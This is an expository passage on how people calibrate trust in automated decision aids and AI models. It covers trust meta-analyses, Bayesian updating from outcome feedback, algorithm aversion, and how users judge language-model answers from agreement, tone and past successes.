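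Understanding might also reduce intervention directly, rather than by increasing trust. A signaller who knows what ARS is about to do has less need to step in as a precaution. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, showing participants more of how the aid had calculated its scores helped them use it more accurately and cut the average time for a correct decision from 18 seconds to 13.5, but it did not change their trust. Those participants were novices who spent two and a half hours on the task, so the result may not apply to the signallers.

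### When motives can vary

A pump has no motives, and a railway company and its signallers both want the trains to run on time. Laboratory aids are usually similar, since nobody has designed them to profit from the participant's mistakes. Competence could therefore have mattered more than good intent in so many comparisons partly because users had no reason to doubt anyone's intentions.

Perceived intent predicts trust much better when people think about AI in general. *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,187 adults across China in September and October 2023, which measured 19 factors that might affect their trust in AI. Warmth, meaning the perceived goodness of AI's intentions towards people, had the highest correlation with trust (0.63), followed by competence (0.60). Together, these two factors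 accounted for 47.3 per cent of the variance in trust, while all 19 accounted for 56.6 per cent.

Warmth and competence ratings overlapped, as competence and responsibility did for the pump, but each also explained some variation in trust that the other did not. Squaring the correlations shows that warmth alone explains about 40 per cent of the variation and competence alone about 36 per cent. Adding competence to warmth explains roughly 7 or 8 percentage points more, and adding warmth to competence explains about 11 more. Competence also made more difference to trust among people who saw AI as warm, which makes sense because skill is a reason to trust someone only if they will use it on your behalf.

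The survey, however, measured a very broad kind of trust. Respondents rated statements such as "I am willing to allow AI to make all decisions", which are hard to answer without considering whose interests AI serves. A radiologist deciding whether to believe a system's mark on a scan has a narrower question to answer. In Yu's meta-analysis, which includes many studies of particular systems, perceived ability had an average correlation of 0.70 with trust, compared with 0.27 for perceived benevolence and 0.20 for perceived integrity. These results may differ from the Chinese survey's because motives matter less for a particular tool than for AI as a whole. The studies also used different questions and came from different countries, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

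Motives can still matter when people are judging a particular system. Li and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people played a collaborative game with computer agents. The players first judged how warm and how competent an agent was, then decided how far to trust it. Customers of a website that recommends whichever kettle earns the shop the most also have good reason to consider motive as well as skill, and an experiment on milk pumps can't show how they would weigh the two.

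The objection limits how far the laboratory result generalizes. Competence seems to be the main basis of trust when users do not doubt an aid's purpose, but it may not be when they suspect that the aid serves someone else.

### Predictors that have nothing to do with performance

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) combined findings from 65 articles and sorted the predictors of trust into those concerning the person, the AI system and the setting. All three groups predicted trust. The system's reliability was a significant predictor, but so was its resemblance to a human, and the researchers note that some of the factors are unrelated to how well the AI performs.

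Yu's larger meta-analysis shows how strong such predictors can be. The correlations below are averages, with a correction for the imprecision of the questionnaires.

| Predictor of trust in AI | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| Attitude towards technology | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 |
| Social influence | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Human-like qualities | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
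| Perceived benevolence | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.41 |
| Transparency | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
| General tendency to trust | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.41 |
| AI performance | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Perceived integrity | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.34 |

Social influence here means a person's belief that people who matter to them think they should use AI. It predicts trust much better than the system's performance does. So does a person's attitude towards technology in general, although that estimate is very imprecise. Age and gender had average correlations with trust close to zero.

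Competence could still be the main basis of trust if many of these factors work by changing perceived competence. For example, a radiologist whose colleagues all recommend a program has some evidence that it is good. Li and colleagues tested this idea statistically and found that warmth and competence accounted for part of the relationship between trust and each of the 17 other factors. But their survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show whether trust or perceived competence came first. People who already trust AI for some other reason may rate it as more competent because they trust it.

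The reply also doesn't cover people whose favourable attitude towards technology may make them ready to trust an aid before they know anything about it. Even where the reply works, it is less reassuring than it sounds, because people may judge competence by irrelevant features. Suppose a human-like voice makes people think a medical chatbot is better at diagnosis. Their trust would be based on perceived competence, as the theory says, but the voice has no bearing on whether the diagnosis is right.

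In *Trust in AI*, a presentation to the US National Academies of results from Kaplan and colleagues, Hancock (2021) said that reliability "remains critical" to trust in AI. But he called the rigorous research on the subject "threadbare" and warned that the team's model could help designers increase trust even in malevolent systems.

In Yu's figures, too, trust correlates more strongly with perceived ability (0.70) than with AI performance (0.24). The correlation with performance is 0.36 in correlational studies, where performance is often itself a rating by the user, but only 0.15 in experiments. These figures may be low partly because Yu's performance category is broad and includes ease of use as well as accuracy. The results for performance also vary widely, and Yu estimates that the middle 80 per cent of true correlations run from −0.09 to 0.56.

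Gegoff and colleagues' result, converted to the same scale, is a correlation of about 0.5, near the top of that range. Their two aids differed a lot in reliability, and their participants knew more than most users do because they found out after every mission whether the advice was right.

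## How users learn competence from results

Outcome feedback is information, received after a decision, about whether the aid's advice was correct. It is the most direct evidence of competence that a user can get, but it is easy to misread. Users start with strong expectations and usually see only a few results, and an aid that worked well last month may have developed a fault since.

### What users expect at the start

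Many people expect a machine to be close to perfect, which psychologists call the perfect automation schema. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students used an automated aid to search for camouflaged soldiers. At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. This expectation is understandable, because a pocket calculator almost never gets a sum wrong and most household machines either work or obviously don't. But it is a poor guide to mammogram software, which has to judge from uncertain evidence and will make mistakes even when it is working properly.

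What people are told about an aid also affects how reliable they judge it to be. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse simulation in which Barg-Walkow and Rogers told different groups of participants that an aid was 60, 75 or 90 per cent reliable. It was 75 per cent reliable for everyone. Participants who heard 60 per cent or the correct 75 per cent underestimated it, while those who heard 90 per cent came closer to the true figure. Perhaps participants gave the aid's errors too much weight, and the exaggerated figure happened to offset this.

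### What ten results should teach

Bayes's rule tells us how far a user with a given expectation should move when results come in. A convenient way to write down a belief about an aid's accuracy is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which works like a memory of a right answers and b wrong ones. The accuracy that the user expects is a/(a + b). After she sees r more right answers and w more wrong ones, it becomes

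(a + r) / (a + b + r + w).

Suppose two radiologists each check the same ten of the software's verdicts against biopsies and find seven right and three wrong. The first began with a belief of Beta(19, 1), as if she had already seen 19 right verdicts and one wrong one, so she expected an accuracy of 0.95. She should now expect (19 + 7)/(20 + 10) = 0.87. The second considered every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely, which is Beta(1, 1), so he should now expect (1 + 7)/(2 + 10) = 0.67.

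Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet they are 20 percentage points apart. Her confidence in the software has fallen, while his has risen. A fall in trust therefore doesn't show that a user has been unfair to an aid, or even that she now thinks less of it than other people do. More results would bring the two closer together, so that after 100 verdicts, 70 of them right, she should expect 0.74 and he should expect 0.70.

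The same arithmetic explains why one error can change a user's estimate more than one success. Because the first radiologist already expects a right answer, seeing one raises her estimate only from 0.950 to 0.952. A single wrong answer lowers it to 0.905, a change 19 times as large.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that when people supervised a simulated process with the help of an aid that diagnosed faults, the aid's failures affected their trust more than its correct recommendations did. Researchers often call this asymmetry a negativity bias, but an unbiased user who expected the aid to be right more often than wrong would show it too, because failures would surprise her more. To demonstrate a bias, an experimenter would have to show that trust fell more than this surprise justified.

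### How little twenty cases reveal

A user with no prejudices at all would still need a lot of results. Suppose one aid is right 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent. Over 20 cases they should make two and four errors on average. But if cases are independent, the chance of exactly k errors in 20 is

C(20, k) × eᵏ × (1 − e)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where e is the error rate and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases go wrong. Adding up the terms, we find that the better aid makes four or more errors 13 per cent of the time, and the worse aid makes two or fewer 21 per cent of the time. It would take roughly 130 cases to tell the two apart with only a one-in-twenty chance of mistaking either for the other.

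A radiologist can learn how often the software misses cancers only from women who have cancer. If ten women in a thousand have it, the radiologist would have to screen about 13,000 women to see 130 cancers.

Users often have to combine a published accuracy figure with the small sample of results they have seen themselves. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied this in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, with 1,994 people recruited online. Participants read about real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a program's prediction and could change their own. Some participants read that the program had been right on 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of a large data set, and others read nothing about its accuracy. After 20 dates, everyone saw their own score and the program's, which was always 80 per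 cent.

Before people saw twenty of the program's results, they followed it more if they had read a high accuracy figure. The stated figure accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in how often they switched to the program's answer after first disagreeing with it. Seeing the results reduced this to about 1.4 per cent, even though the stated figure came from a test on a much larger sample.

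This looks like an overreaction if the new dates resemble those in the test. The test covered 500 people, so a user who took the 90 per cent figure at face value could start from Beta(450, 50). Sixteen right answers out of 20 should then lower her estimate only from 0.900 to 0.896. An aid that really is 90 per cent accurate will do this badly or worse 13 per cent of the time. Yin and colleagues point out that a program's performance can change on data unlike its test data, and a user who suspects this has good reason to give her own 20 cases more weight.

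Sometimes recent results are so bad that a user ought to doubt the program's stated accuracy. In a second experiment, the program got only 55 per cent of the first 20 dates right. A program with a true accuracy of 90 per cent would do that badly about six times in 100,000. After seeing this score, participants who had been told the program was 90 per cent accurate followed it no more than those who had been told 60 per cent, as far as the experiment could detect. In a third experiment, which compared stated figures of 50 and 90 per cent, the higher figure still had some effect after an equally poor start.

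The third experiment also varied the program's early score while keeping its later predictions identical. People followed the program more after a better score, regardless of the advertised accuracy they had read, so ordinary users learn from results. Yin and colleagues suggest that they learn partly by comparing the program's score with their own, since trust tended to rise when the program had done better, except when it had fallen far short of its advertised accuracy.

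### How trust falls and recovers

Users more often see results one at a time than as a single score after 20 cases, and their trust changes along the way. Lee and Moray's classic 1992 experiment on this used a simulated pasteurisation plant like Muir and Moray's. Trust grew while the plant ran well, fell when a fault occurred, and then recovered. John Lee's 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of a fault were spread over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous.

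Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce. With some of the constants multiplied out, it is

Tₜ = 0.570Tₜ₋₁ − 0.740Fₜ + 0.296Fₜ₋₁ + 0.062Pₜ − 0.013Pₜ₋₁.

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, and the subscripts mark the present trial and the one before. P is performance, as a percentage of the best that operator and plant together could achieve. F is the size of the fault, or how far the plant departed from the operator's setting. It is coded from 1 for a 15 per cent error to 4 for a 35 per cent error. We can set F to zero when there is no fault.

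If performance stays at 80 per cent and there are no faults, trust settles at about 9.1. A 35 per cent fault that lasts one trial and does not affect performance immediately lowers trust by 0.740 × 4, or about 3 points, to 6.2. Trust then recovers to 8.6 on the next trial and 8.8 on the one after. If the fault persists instead, most of the loss comes on the first trial, with trust falling from 9.1 to 6.2, then to 5.7, and eventually to about 5.

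The equation includes only one previous trial because adding earlier ones did not improve the fit. Earlier trials still affected the operators' trust, though, because each trial carried over 57 per cent of the trust from the one before. After five trials, about 6 per cent of an old level of trust remained.

This differs from the radiologists' arithmetic, in which every result counts equally, however old it is. Equal weighting is right if the aid's competence never changes. If the aid can break down, be repaired or be updated, old results should count for less. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, found that people do give older results less weight. Participants drove a simulated farm vehicle with a collision warning system whose errors came early, late or throughout. The more recent the errors, the lower participants rated the system's reliability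 and their trust in it.

How fast users should forget an aid's past results depends on how fast the aid changes, so no single constant will suit every case. Raeth and Reising, who wanted a version for fighter pilots, assumed that experienced pilots would average over a longer history than novices. The assumption is plausible, but they tested it only in a computer simulation, with no pilots. The original constants are also less general than they look, because they come from inexperienced operators at one simulated plant.

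The dip and recovery also appeared in a driving simulator, where 31 people rated their trust in an automated car from 1 to 7 as it repeatedly overtook other traffic on a motorway. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway and stopped safely at the roadside. Their average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, then returned to 5.7 after the next successful manoeuvre. In a second experiment, some drivers learned beforehand what could cause a malfunction and experienced one during practice. When it happened again, their trust fell only from 5.75 to 5.67, compared with a fall from 5.60 to 5.13 among drivers without this preparation. These groups had only 11 or 12 drivers each, and nobody came to harm, which must have made it easier to trust the car again.

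Trust may not recover even when an aid improves. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) had people judge across 300 trials whether an image contained more blue or more orange, with an aid recommending an answer each time. For one group, the aid's reliability fell in steps from 100 per cent to 50 per cent, and trust declined after a delay. For another group, reliability rose from 50 per cent, which is chance level, to 100 per cent, but trust still declined.

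No reasonable way of counting results would produce this. A user who started from the flat Beta(1, 1) prior and gave every trial equal weight would have put the aid's accuracy at about 50 per cent after the first 50 trials and 75 per cent after all 300. But the participants never learned which recommendations were right. They only glimpsed each image, and its colours were split 51 to 49, so they may not have noticed that the aid improved. They may also have stopped paying attention to it after the first few dozen trials. In a further experiment the aid began at 70 per cent accuracy, and trust rose as the aid improved. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should not start using an automated system until it is reasonably reliable. This is sensible, but users who could see the results might well come to trust an aid that started badly.

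Even feedback on every trial doesn't guarantee that people will use an aid well. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, 36 students decided whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. They did 400 trials alone, 400 with an aid that was right 82 per cent of the time and 400 with one that was right half the time. With two possible answers, the second aid was no better than guessing, so the best policy was to ignore it. Yet students took longer to reach correct answers with it than with no aid. They may have kept consulting it, or just found it distracting.

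Zhang and colleagues also left four students out of the analysis because, on difficult shapes, they were wrong more than half the time when the better aid was wrong. The researchers took this to mean that the students weren't engaged, but it could equally mean that they had learned to follow the better aid every time. As with the camouflaged soldiers, that is the best policy for anyone who does worse alone than the aid and can't tell when it is mistaken.

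In a second experiment, the aids appeared in random order instead of in separate blocks. Students' performance then depended less on an aid's overall reliability and more on whether its advice was right on that particular trial. Keeping track of how reliable several aids are is presumably harder than learning about one at a time. People who move between several programs in a working day face the same difficulty.

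### Abandoning the better forecaster

In most of the experiments so far, researchers asked users how much they trusted an aid. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet money on one. In the first of five studies, 361 participants played university admissions officers and forecast how real MBA students had performed, as a percentile of their class, from details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for ten official rounds, and they earned a dollar for each counted forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

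Before choosing whether to bet on their own forecasts or a model's, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they turned out. Another group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

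Participants had heard that the model was sophisticated and built by thoughtful analysts, but then they saw its forecasts miss by an average of 23 percentiles. Less than a fifth of the forecasts came within five percentiles. Participants who had expected better should have lost confidence in the model, but it was a mistake to prefer a forecaster who was even less accurate.

Even that mistake is partly excusable in this study. People's own forecasts were off by 27 percentiles on average, and a gap of that size is easy to miss over 15 rounds. Only about two thirds of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. The others had some evidence, though misleading, for trusting their own forecasts.

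This excuse mostly did not apply in two further studies. Participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and the model's average error was about 4 places, compared with more than 8 for the participants. At least nine in ten of those who saw both perform saw the model do better. Yet those who saw both were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only those who had seen the model do better, the difference was clear in the larger study, with 1,036 participants, but not statistically significant in the smaller one, with 410.

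Misjudging the model's competence doesn't fully explain why people chose human forecasts over it. In the larger airline study, people who had seen both sets of forecasts were still more confident in the model than in themselves, with average ratings of 3.36 and 2.90 out of 5. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. Some may have enjoyed making the forecasts, or felt they would mind a loss less if they had caused it themselves. But pride in their own work can't fully explain the choice either, because seeing the model perform also made people less willing to use it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

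The studies also found that people judged the model more harshly than the human. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's larger errors significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one. Different expectations could account for some of this. Participants who had seen no forecasts had more confidence in the model than in the human, so confidence in the model had more room to drop, and few people expect a person to predict a student's career accurately. *The dynamics of trust*, which compares automated and human partners in two simulated process-control experiments, reports that trust affected which tasks people handed over to either kind of partner, but the relationship was weaker when the partner was human.

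### Is a sharp drop unreasonable?

The mean of Beta(19, 1) drops by less than five percentage points after one error. People often seem to react much more strongly than that, although a trust rating isn't a probability, so we can't compare the sizes directly. The stronger reaction may not be irrational, because the arithmetic assumes that the aid has one fixed accuracy and that its errors are independent. Many machines fail differently. When the antenna cable on the *Royal Majesty* came loose, the ship's reported positions kept drifting further from the truth, so an officer who had caught one bad position should have stopped trusting any of them.

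Suppose a user thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her aid has a hidden fault. If it is sound, it is right 95 per cent of the time, and if it is faulty, it is right only half the time. She therefore expects an accuracy of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.93. Then it makes an error. The probability that it is faulty becomes

(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.34,

and the accuracy she should expect falls to 0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.50, or about 0.79. A second error in a row would take it down to 0.57.

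One mistake has lowered the user's estimate of the aid by 13 percentage points, without any error on her part. Her trust should also recover quickly. A faulty aid would probably not get four answers right in a row, so four right answers would return her estimate to where it started. The user with the Beta(19, 1) belief would need 19 right answers. Lee and Moray's operators and the simulated drivers also showed a steep fall in trust followed by a quick recovery, which is roughly what we'd expect from people who suspect a fault and then see evidence against it.

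This way of thinking also explains why some errors reduce trust more than others. In one pair of experiments, people looked for targets on a screen with the help of an aid. They trusted the aid less when it missed targets that were easy to see than when it missed only difficult ones, and they also disagreed with it more on difficult targets. Suppose a sound aid misses one easy target in a hundred and one difficult target in three, while a faulty aid misses half of both. If a user initially sees a 5 per cent chance that the aid is faulty, one difficult miss raises that probability to only 7 per cent, but one easy miss raises it to 72 per cent.

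A system's failure on an easy case suggests that it will fail on harder ones only if what is easy for a person is also easy for the machine. A colleague who overlooks an obvious tumour is probably tired or badly trained, so it is reasonable to worry about his subtler cases. Software may miss the same tumour because of an odd shadow and still be excellent at detecting faint ones that people overlook. In the target experiments, participants who had seen easy misses did worse overall because they turned down help with the difficult targets.

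Knowing why an aid errs can let users tell whether an error is a sign of something worse. Dzindolet and colleagues found in their 2003 studies that students who had watched an aid make mistakes came to distrust even reliable aids, unless they were told why the aid might err. This fits the hidden-fault account, since an error with a known cause is less suspicious. The prepared drivers behaved the same way. But the explanation also increased trust and reliance when they were unwarranted, because it removed a reason for suspicion without showing that the aid was competent.

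A sharp drop in trust can be a fair response to an early, unexplained error, but it gets harder to defend as the record grows. By the end of the airline practice rounds, participants could see from ten results that the model's errors were mostly small and their own were larger. A hidden fault would matter to the bet only if it made the model less accurate than they were, and they had just seen it do better.

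### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasters are about as well placed to learn from results as any user could be. A forecaster who consults an AI model on Monday gets a predicted position for the storm on Thursday, and on Thursday she can compare it with the storm's actual position. Following or ignoring the model doesn't change the storm's path, so she can check the advice she rejected as well as the advice she took. Different models predict the same storms, so one model can't look better merely because it had easier cases.

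She also learns more from each case than the radiologist does, because she can see how many miles off a predicted position was, while the radiologist learns only whether a verdict on a scan was right or wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model's three-day forecasts are on average 20 miles more accurate than another's, and that this gap varies between forecasts with a standard deviation of 100 miles. The uncertainty in the average gap after n independent forecasts is 100/√n miles. After 100 forecasts it is 10 miles, so a real advantage of 20 miles would usually show.

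A forecaster needs more time than it seems to collect 100 independent forecasts. An average Atlantic season has about 14 named storms. If each lasts a week and she gets a new forecast every six hours, she will see nearly 400 in a season, but forecasts for the same storm tend to be wrong together. If a model has the winds steering a storm wrong on Monday morning, it will probably still have them wrong on Monday evening. A season therefore gives her the equivalent of more than 14 independent tests but far fewer than 400. For storms that strengthen suddenly just before landfall, when a mistake can do the most harm, she may have only one or two cases a year to learn from.

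## Judging competence without seeing results

Hurricane forecasters find out within days whether a model was right, but many users of decision aids find out much later or never. If a university rejects an applicant on a computer program's advice, nobody will ever see how she would have done there. If a chatbot recommends a cream for a rash and the rash clears up, the user can't tell whether the cream helped, because the rash might have cleared up without it.

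Users in this position go by other signs. They notice whether the aid agrees with them, how its answers sound, how well it does on other tasks, and whatever they can see of the process behind an answer. Bayes's rule gives a test for any such sign:

odds that the answer is right, given the sign = odds beforehand × (share of right answers with the sign / share of wrong answers with the sign).

Suppose a chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time and sounds confident in 95 per cent of its right answers and 90 per cent of its wrong ones. A confident answer then has a 71 per cent chance of being right, so a user learns almost nothing from the confident tone. If only 30 per cent of the wrong answers sounded confident, the chance would be 88 per cent.

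### Agreement with the user's own view

People tend to rate advisers who agree with them more highly, and they do the same with programs. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) gave 301 people a speed-dating task that Yin and colleagues had used in 2019. Participants made a prediction about each date, saw a program's prediction, and could then change their own. The first 20 dates were ones on which most people feel sure of their answer. The program matched the majority's prediction on 40, 70 or 100 per cent of these dates, depending on the group. It was right on 14 of the 20 in every group, and participants were not told any results.

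All groups then saw the same predictions for ten dates that people find harder to predict. Participants who had encountered the most agreeable program switched to its prediction more often than those who had encountered the least agreeable one, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought it was more accurate, competent and reliable. They followed it more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

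Lu and Yin chose the first 20 dates so that most people would be confidently wrong about six. The program that agreed with participants most often was wrong about the same six, so it couldn't have corrected any of those mistakes. The program that agreed least often got all six right and made six mistakes on dates that most people judged correctly. So participants relied most on the program that could do the least to improve their judgement.

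It still isn't foolish to use agreement as a sign. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the user is right with probability h, the aid is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a).

Users can judge an aid by how often it agrees with them, but this works best for users who are already accurate and so need the aid least. A radiologist who is right 95 per cent of the time will agree with a 90 per cent accurate aid on 86 per cent of scans, and with a 70 per cent accurate aid on 68 per cent, so she can tell the two apart without seeing any biopsy results. A trainee who is right 60 per cent of the time will agree with them on 58 and 54 per cent of scans, which is hardly a difference. Someone who guesses will agree with every aid half the time.

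Even experts can't reliably judge a system's competence by how often it agrees with them if it shares their errors. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 of 100 scans correctly. One program learned from her hospital's old diagnoses and picked up the same habits, so it agrees with her on all 100, including the 20 she gets wrong. Another program is right about 90 scans, and its ten errors are all on scans she reads correctly, so it agrees with her on only 70. If she goes by agreement, the first program looks perfect and the second mediocre, even though the first can't correct any of her mistakes and the second is right on all 20 scans she misreads.

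Errors of this kind are likely whenever the user and the aid rely on the same evidence or teachers. The alarm on the *Royal Majesty* did not sound because it compared two positions calculated from the same speed and compass readings.

People seem to stop judging a program by how often it agrees with them once they are told how accurate it is. In another experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 dates that the program had been right about either 50 or 80 per cent of them. Participants then relied on the program more if they had heard the higher figure, and how often they had agreed with it earlier had no significant effect. Among those who heard 80 per cent, people who had often disagreed with the program followed it slightly more, though this could be chance.

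Lu and Yin suggest that these people had begun to doubt themselves, and they would have had good reason to. If someone disagreed with the program on half the dates and then learned that it was right on 80 per cent, she could have been right on at most 70 per cent, made up of the half on which they agreed and the 20 per cent on which the program was wrong.

Agreement also seems to matter less when people start without a firm view. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022), 493 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. The researchers switched between two equally accurate programs so that the advice matched a participant's own prediction on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. The amount of agreement had little effect on how far people followed the advice later. More agreement made them more confident in their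 predictions, but only if they never learned the outcomes.

These participants were correct on only 45 per cent of the hard cases, slightly worse than a coin toss. By the formula above, agreement with the program on such cases is almost useless for judging its competence, so they were right to disregard that agreement. The researchers had also given them better evidence by telling them that the program's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities matched how often rearrests happened.

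Novices face a different risk, which appeared in Lu and Yin's last experiment. People who had agreed with a program on cases they felt sure about relied on it less after disagreeing with it on other such cases. Among people who had agreed with it mainly on cases they were unsure of, these disagreements made no detectable difference. Someone who feels unsure about most cases may therefore ignore the few times she has good reason to think the aid is wrong.

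### How the answer sounds

A language model's answers give users explanations, technical terms, references and a tone of voice to judge, as well as a verdict. In people, some of these features can indicate competence. Someone who uses the vocabulary of dermatology correctly has probably spent years around dermatologists and learned other things from them too. A language model learns the vocabulary of every field from its training text, so it can describe a rash in fluent medical prose whether or not it has identified the rash.

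*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge from an answer's text whether it is right. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions ranged from trivia to professional exams, and most participants had no special knowledge of the exam subjects. The researchers also recorded the probability that each model assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all old by 2026 standards.

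The researchers scored these estimates by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants scored about 0.59 or 0.60 for all three models. The probabilities therefore contained a fair amount of information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached readers.

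Participants also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. This finding needs some caution, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range from doubtful to near-certain answers, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. Anyone who expected the models' usual accuracy would have overestimated their score on these questions. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

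In a further experiment, 179 people saw a model's answers, each with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. People's confidence closely followed the stated certainty. It also rose with the length of the explanation, but the extra text did not help them spot errors. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

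A longer explanation could help by giving readers more steps to check, but checking takes knowledge that these readers mostly lacked. When they overruled a model on a multiple-choice question, their own answers were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answers they had rejected were right 39 per cent of the time. A physicist might do much better with an explanation of a physics problem, because she could find the wrong step.

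Stated doubt is a more promising sign than length, but only if the model expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong. In this experiment, the researchers' instructions determined the wording, regardless of the model's internal probability. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched that probability, people made more accurate estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A reader can't tell from the words "I am sure" whether the chatbot is more likely to be right when it uses them. To find out, she would have to compare its sure and unsure answers on questions she can check.

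Users who can't see the results of acting on a chatbot's answer can still open a cited page and check whether it supports the answer. If they don't open it, the reference is just another feature of the answer's style, and it should persuade them only if they know that the chatbot rarely attaches references to wrong answers.

### Success on other tasks

A user who has seen a chatbot solve one problem will form some expectation about whether it will solve the next. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people use to form this expectation the "human generalization function". They write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's belief that the model f will answer question x correctly after they have seen its answer to another question, x′. The function describes how people infer, and the same habits may give people accurate expectations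 of one model but mislead them about another.

To measure how seeing one answer changes people's expectations about another, Vafa and colleagues collected nearly 19,000 examples in an online survey. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. A statistical model trained on the survey data estimated the chance of a revision at 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

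Inferences that seemed sensible were often wrong. Participants who saw Llama 2, a language model from Meta, solve a puzzle about footballers swapping positions became more confident that it would solve a second, almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also describe how a better model can serve a user worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will naturally assume that it can solve single-variable problems too.

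Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of three kinds, one of which is arithmetic. She gives the arithmetic model only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. She gives a stronger model all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones that she believes. If a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her, she would have been better off with the weaker model.

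There is less evidence that this happens with real models. Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models on how well their answers matched people's expectations, as estimated by the statistical model. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest when right and wrong answers had equal weight, but lowest when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

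At that weighting, however, the scores ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. The score is then roughly one minus people's average confidence in a model's wrong answers, so people would have been a little over 60 per cent confident in the wrong answers of either model. Because each score is a share of the best score possible for that model, it also doesn't reflect how many answers the model gets wrong. A user could easily end up believing fewer false answers from GPT-4, the stronger model.

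People's sense of difficulty probably causes many of these failed inferences. Someone who can solve a hard equation can nearly always solve an easy one, so difficulty is a good guide to what a person can do. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people apply the same reasoning to machines, using 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. The study measured difficulty by the share of people who got a problem wrong. GPT-3.5 solved 82 per cent of the problems and people solved 67 per cent, but a problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether GPT-3.5 would solve it.

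The 911 participants who forecast GPT-3.5's results expected it to struggle with the problems people find hard. As problems got harder, their forecasts fell about half as steeply as those of participants forecasting another person's results. They also lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. A current model would probably solve almost all of these problems, so this mismatch is out of date. But expecting a model to struggle where people do can still mislead users about any model whose failures follow a different pattern.

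In a further experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between an AI and a human solver, learning each time whether their pick had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66 per cent of the time on both blue and green problems, while humans succeeded 78 per cent of the time on blue problems and 23 per cent on green ones. Participants then chose a solver for ten problems of each colour. The best plan was to give the blue problems to humans and the green ones to the AI, which would give an average of 14.4 successes out of 20.

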